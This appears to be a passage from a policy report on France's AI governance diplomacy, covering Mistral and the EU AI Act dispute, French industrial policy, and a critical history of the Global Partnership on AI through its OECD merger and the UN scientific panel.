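This last argument is weak for the upper tier. Epoch cites Anthropic's Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and estimates that its training compute was 3.6 times the threshold. Reaching the threshold would then have cost about ten million dollars, which few very small companies can spend on one training run. Those that adapt other companies' models, as O's new education business does, become subject to the rules for developers only if they use more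 than a third of the original training compute. O also told the deputies that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, but the law requires only notification.

In his favour, O regretted that the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI, including those involving children, even though his new company sells AI products to parents and the rules would cost him money.

### The French case

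The better argument for the French position is about dependence on foreign technology. Chatelain, who was no ally of O's, said that French users relied on non-European companies for 80% of their cloud services. O warned that an American government could one day switch those services off. Without Mistral, he argued, large French companies and the army would have to buy their AI from the United States. He expected regulation always to come too late, and concluded that Europe needed its own companies to defend its values.

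French officials also suspected that fear of AI served the companies already in the lead. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the report of the national AI commission that Bouverot had co-chaired. The commission suggested that talk of severe risk was helping to justify barriers to entry. It cited an American order that made computing companies report foreigners who trained powerful models, which it saw as an attempt to slow foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier.

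France proposes open models as the remedy. A customer who can download a model and run it on any machine does not depend on a single supplier, and a newcomer can build on it cheaply. Pouget noted that Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, five years before Mistral existed, so France did not invent the principle to suit the company.

Mistral has followed the principle of openness unevenly. In February 2024, it kept its new flagship model closed as it announced a partnership with Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024). This was awkward because Mistral had presented itself as the open alternative to American firms and had fought the Act's rules on models only months before. By contrast, anyone can download and reuse the weights (the trained parameters) of Mistral Large 3, although the European Open Source AI Index found no training code. Openness also does not address safety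 advocates' main worry, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied.

The largest companies have not behaved as if strict rules protected them, although the claim that only they can afford such rules is plausible. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that mainly American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the code of practice that accompanies the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The groups also concluded that large companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early in the drafting. This supports a different French worry, that big companies have too much say over the rules.

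### National champions and diplomacy

The dispute in Brussels also came up in commentary on France's summit diplomacy. Pouget, who found the French message of openness appealing, wrote in July 2024 that France had almost sunk the AI Act. He warned that to build a coalition, France would have to convince others that its concerns were genuine and "not simply about protecting France's own would-be international AI champions".

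Bouverot did little to remove that suspicion. On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit, she told deputies that it was an opportunity to promote French solutions and companies while working with allies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris* (2025). She said the goal was to develop French solutions and then European ones. She described a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese, based on smaller open-source models for specific uses, and named Mistral among those who had chosen it. She preferred the models to be French or European, but thought it more important that people build useful applications on them.

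Part of the charge is easy to prove, because she said openly that promoting French companies was an aim of the summit. Transformer complained of "endless promotions of Mistral and other French startups" and saw O's career as proof of a revolving door between government and industry. By then, however, O had been out of his advisory role at Mistral for a year, and host governments commonly promote their own industries. The objection is stronger because France was also chairing talks about the rules such companies should follow, and had recently tried to lighten those rules in Brussels.

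Nothing in the joint paper or in O's testimony ties Verdier to the French position of 2023. The paper names no official, and the economy ministry was responsible for industrial policy. Verdier's duty to defend French companies and his preference for few new rules brought his position close to O's, but his own remedy for corporate dominance was digital commons.

### Regulation and state purchasing since 2025

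Mistral accepted the rules once they were in force. It signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI* in Europe Alternatives, a directory of European software. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the code, while other developers must explain how else they comply and can expect more requests for information. Mistral has also completed a summary of training data for one of its small models, Ministral 3 3B, disclosing that it trained the model on users' interactions unless they opted out.

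By the summer of 2026 the Act's rules on models applied, and the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August. Meanwhile the EU was postponing other parts of the Act. The European Parliament took up an amending law after its committees had approved a provisional agreement on it, and at O's hearing Chatelain said the duties for high-risk uses were the ones facing delay. This was nearly the reverse of what France had asked for in 2023, when it wanted Europe to regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves.

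At home, the French state has used its purchasing power. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that from 16 June the government would give all state employees AI tools based on a French model and forbid them to use services such as ChatGPT. The stated reason was to protect sensitive data.

On 10 September two ministers signed a three-year pact with industry groups to identify, test and deploy French and European technology in the administration, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. They modelled it on how France maintains its defence industry. Participating companies must have their headquarters and industrial capacity in France and must not be subject to extraterritorial foreign laws. The government says the pact gives nobody privileged access to state contracts. But its members will help define the state's needs and technical standards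 before any tender begins, an advantage that a German or Dutch competitor will not have.

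## The Global Partnership on AI and the charge that it achieved little

On 7 June 2018, Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced plans for an International Panel on AI, France's most ambitious attempt to build an international institution for AI. According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel was to analyse AI "in order to guide AI policy development", write reports at its members' request and become a global point of reference. Critics say that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which grew out of this plan, never came close to filling that role.

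### American objections and the launch

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and presented the panel's mandate at a G7 conference that December. France took over the presidency in 2019. That May, Cédric O, then France's minister for digital affairs, and his Canadian counterpart, Navdeep Bains, published a draft declaration of the panel's values. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Britain, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest, and the ministers planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). But the leaders at Biarritz that August only acknowledged the project, according to the French launch announcement, published by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore as *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

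The United States was the only G7 country that stayed out of the partnership. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer at the White House, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, the organisation of advanced economies, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed. Cédric O replied that Western countries needed common rules to keep AI from developing on the Chinese model.

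The Americans changed their minds in May 2020, when they held the G7 presidency. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) presented GPAI as a way for democracies to answer China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer, said in an Associated Press story, printed as Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*, that the Americans also joined because the negotiators had changed the group's scope. He said the Americans had worked hard to make clear that it would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body". Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. O had wanted common rules, but France had to accept a body that could not write them to get the Americans to join.

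### How GPAI worked

Under GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), which members approved in Tokyo, ministers met once a year to set the direction, and officials from every member met three times a year to approve projects and budgets. A decision needed a two-thirds majority if a member objected to it.

The experts were unpaid and served as individuals. Each member could nominate up to three experts, and others could apply. They worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Each year the groups proposed projects, and a steering committee of six government representatives and six experts turned the proposals into a work plan for the officials to approve. The experts then wrote the reports or built the tools, and they alone were responsible for the content.

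The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat in Paris. The secretariat served the governments and had to stay out of technical matters. Two support centres served the experts. Inria ran the Paris centre, which supported the groups on work and on innovation, and a centre in Montreal supported the other two groups. The centres received none of the secretariat's budget and depended on their own governments for funding.

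### The case against GPAI

The fullest critique is Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), published two months after GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote it, used to run the OECD directorate responsible for that work. He had seen GPAI up close, but he was also judging a rival of his old organisation, and he concluded that the OECD was the solution to GPAI's faults.

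His history contains errors. He put Canada's G7 presidency in 2017 and France's in 2018, each a year too early. He also wrote that American membership led to the change of name from International Panel to Global Partnership, but WIRED was already using the new name before the United States joined. American objections may still have prompted the change. These errors don't undermine his account of how GPAI worked, which rests on three complaints.

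Wyckoff's first complaint was that Canada and France kept control. Their centres organised all the substantive work, so other countries, and the OECD itself, had no clear way to contribute and came to feel that GPAI did not belong to them. The other members had considerable formal power. They approved every project, decided which centre would support each group, and could individually block any significant outside funding that a centre arranged. The chair also rotated, and by June 2024 Japan had its own centre in Tokyo. But Canada and France still had a great deal of influence over what got done, because for most of GPAI's independent life they alone employed the staff.

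The second complaint, about money, is easier to check. Wyckoff explained that governments find it nearly impossible to pay money to another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had also suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The result was uncertainty and a high turnover of staff. He estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. In GPAI (2024), the concept note for the merger, the secretariat gave the existing contribution as €54,000 per member. Had all 29 members paid, that would have come to:

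29 × €54,000 = €1,566,000 a year

This excludes whatever Canada, France and Japan spent on their centres, so GPAI as a whole had more money. But the only part that all members were expected to fund had well under half of Wyckoff's minimum, and even that was not guaranteed.

Wyckoff considered the third problem, a confused mission, the most fundamental. Experts joined expecting to make policy recommendations. Governments, including those of the United States and some large European countries, insisted from the outset that policy was the job of officials and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking incidents.

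The founding texts support him on this. The 2018 mandate was to guide policy, but by 2022 members had agreed that GPAI would focus on applying AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", though its projects should still "help inform their policy-making" and its experts could make practical recommendations. Those terms were ambiguous enough that experts could reasonably have thought they were invited to advise governments, while governments could just as reasonably have thought they had declined such advice.

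The judgement that GPAI produced little of use has weaker support, because Wyckoff did not review its projects individually or count their users. Its defenders have not done so either. *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI*, from the Government of Slovenia, a founding member, praises GPAI as a forum for cooperation among like-minded countries and notes that Slovenian experts were active in three fields, but names no project they completed. Wyckoff and the Slovenian government both have a stake in the matter, and neither measured whether any government changed a policy or adopted a tool because of GPAI.

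Wyckoff did credit GPAI with one clear success, the growth of its membership from 15 to 29 in four years to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. He called this an impressive diplomatic achievement and attributed it to the vision of Canada and France. This counts in France's favour as evidence that countries wanted to join, though they may not have gained much from membership.

### The merger of 2024

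GPAI's own papers are better evidence of trouble than any outside critique. The agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a new one and failed, so they extended the old one by six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, then met five times and offered two options: take the secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint body with the OECD under GPAI's name. In March 2024 the members chose the joint body, and they announced it in New Delhi in July. The main changes were these:

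| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 | 44 countries at the start |
| Decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objected | Consensus |
| Funding of the secretariat | Voluntary equal shares of €54,000 | Mainly the OECD's core budget, plus €20,000 from each member outside the OECD |
| Drafting of reports | Experts, with help from the centres | The secretariat, in consultation with experts |
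| Responsibility for reports | The experts who wrote them | All members, who must approve each one |
| Support centres | Ran the experts' meetings and supported their projects | Observers in the main assembly, with seats on an advisory steering group |

The new arrangement deals with two of Wyckoff's complaints. The centres in Paris and Montreal can no longer dominate the work, and the secretariat has a steadier income. Parker's 2020 warning about duplication also looks sound, since the GPAI secretariat argued that the merger would avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats".

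In exchange, the experts gave up some of their independence. They can still publish outside the official programme under an "affiliated" brand, but they have to find their own funding and give members three weeks to comment. Anything published under GPAI's own name needs the consent of every member, so one government can hold up a finding it dislikes. Members promised each other "equal footing", but GPAI's budget has to pass as part of the OECD's overall budget, so countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, have less say over the money than OECD members do.

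The figure of 44 countries also needs some care, because the merger brought in every OECD country that did not yet belong to GPAI, and only six of the 44 were outside the OECD. By 2026 Malta and Saudi Arabia had joined, bringing the total to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Applicants must show that they actively promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, but Saudi Arabia's admission makes that condition hard to take at face value.

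GPAI has more than 500 experts, an assembly that meets twice a year, and centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo that test projects and help expand them. Its ministerial council met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit. GPAI has kept its name but is now in practice the OECD's AI programme with eight additional countries.

### Was GPAI meant to deal with frontier AI?

Safety advocates could also complain, though Wyckoff did not, that GPAI did little about the most dangerous systems, but its founders never gave it that task. The 2018 mandate listed eight sample themes, including privacy, trust in AI and the future of work. None concerned catastrophic misuse or loss of control, which is unsurprising given that ChatGPT was still four years away.

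However, the GPAI terms of 2022 excluded no area of risk except national defence, and members agreed to assess the evidence on AI's effects "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis". That wording closely follows the climate panel's mandate, and it was broad enough to cover frontier models if members had wanted to study them.

In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, published in October 2023, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues called for a new body, inspired by the climate panel, to assess the evidence on AI safety. The group included the heads of two AI companies and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. The body they proposed was close to the one Macron and Trudeau had announced five years earlier, but with a narrower focus. Governments at Bletchley then commissioned Bengio's safety report, and GPAI lost its best chance of taking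 on the work.

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi that December. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, found their declaration more favourable to innovation than the Bletchley one, and read it as implying that some compromises on safety might be necessary. Deepak P. is a computer scientist, not a safety campaigner, and thinks governments worry too much about "AI safety" and too little about discrimination and secrecy.

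The merger brought GPAI somewhat closer to frontier AI, but only in a supporting role. Brookings expected GPAI to support the G7's Hiroshima process, which has a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems.

### Verdier's share

Macron and Trudeau announced the panel four months before the government appointed Verdier, so the idea was not his. The French announcement of 2020, as carried by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, described the launch as crowning "two years of work by the French digital diplomacy" and its Canadian partners. Verdier led that diplomacy for most of the period, so he can claim part of the credit for bringing 15 founders together. He also bears some responsibility for a design that left its funding and mission unsettled, though the ministry called him only "associated" with the project and the Americans insisted on the narrower remit.

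In his 2026 essay for the Open Government Partnership, Verdier credited French leadership with initiatives including GPAI, the Paris Call on security in cyberspace and the Christchurch Call against terrorist content. He also wrote that "to date, there is no structured international governance of AI". The statements are compatible, since a partnership without rules is not a system of governance, but together they amount to a concession that six years of GPAI had not produced the global reference point its founders promised. Verdier added that broad principles are not enough without institutions and concrete cooperation, the areas where GPAI was weakest. He also has a professional connection to GPAI, because the foundation he now heads belongs to the institute that runs the Paris centre.

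The Paris summit gave Verdier a chance to bring order to the many initiatives competing with GPAI. But his working group never published its review of existing initiatives, so governments learned nothing from it about whether GPAI worked.

### Rivals at the United Nations

In *ChatGPT, et après*, three members of the French parliament's science and technology office (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) surveyed plans for world governance of AI two months before the summit. They counted about ten, from bodies including the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7, GPAI and the BRICS group, and thought having so many was inefficient. They wanted the summit to place the whole subject under the UN, which they considered the only fully legitimate organisation for it.

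They were judging the number of initiatives, not GPAI's performance. Their summary lists GPAI and the OECD as separate projects four months after the two had merged, which suggests that the merger attracted little notice in Paris. Their first recommendation was that the summit abandon an exclusive focus on risk, so they were not writing as safety advocates.

Wyckoff argued almost the opposite. He thought small groups of like-minded countries move faster and avoid gridlock, and their agreements can spread. His example was the OECD's AI principles, which grew out of G7 talks and then became the basis for the G20's. He advised the UN to convene the existing networks instead of building a new organisation. The organisers of Verdier's theme wanted to coordinate the initiatives rather than replace them, so they were closer to Wyckoff than to their own parliament.

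The UN went ahead with a scientific panel anyway. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres announced in New Delhi that the General Assembly had confirmed 40 experts for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). At the same session, Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, compared the panel to the climate panel. Bouverot, who was also there, named France's nominee, Joëlle Barral. France was now supporting a new version of the body it had proposed in 2018.

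On 1 July 2026, the panel published its first report, written for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, companies and civil society in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel estimated that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, The Next Web (2026) reported. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which the technology has often moved on by the time policymakers have reliable data. Kawamori reported in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

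The panel reported on the most severe risks within five months of its confirmation. Its experts serve in a personal capacity and do not need every government's approval, as GPAI now does. The panel's weakness is American hostility. Kratsios, who had negotiated the United States' entry into GPAI in 2020 and was now back in the White House, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. The United States remains a member of GPAI, whose limits he had helped to set. China has never joined GPAI, but it has a seat at the UN.
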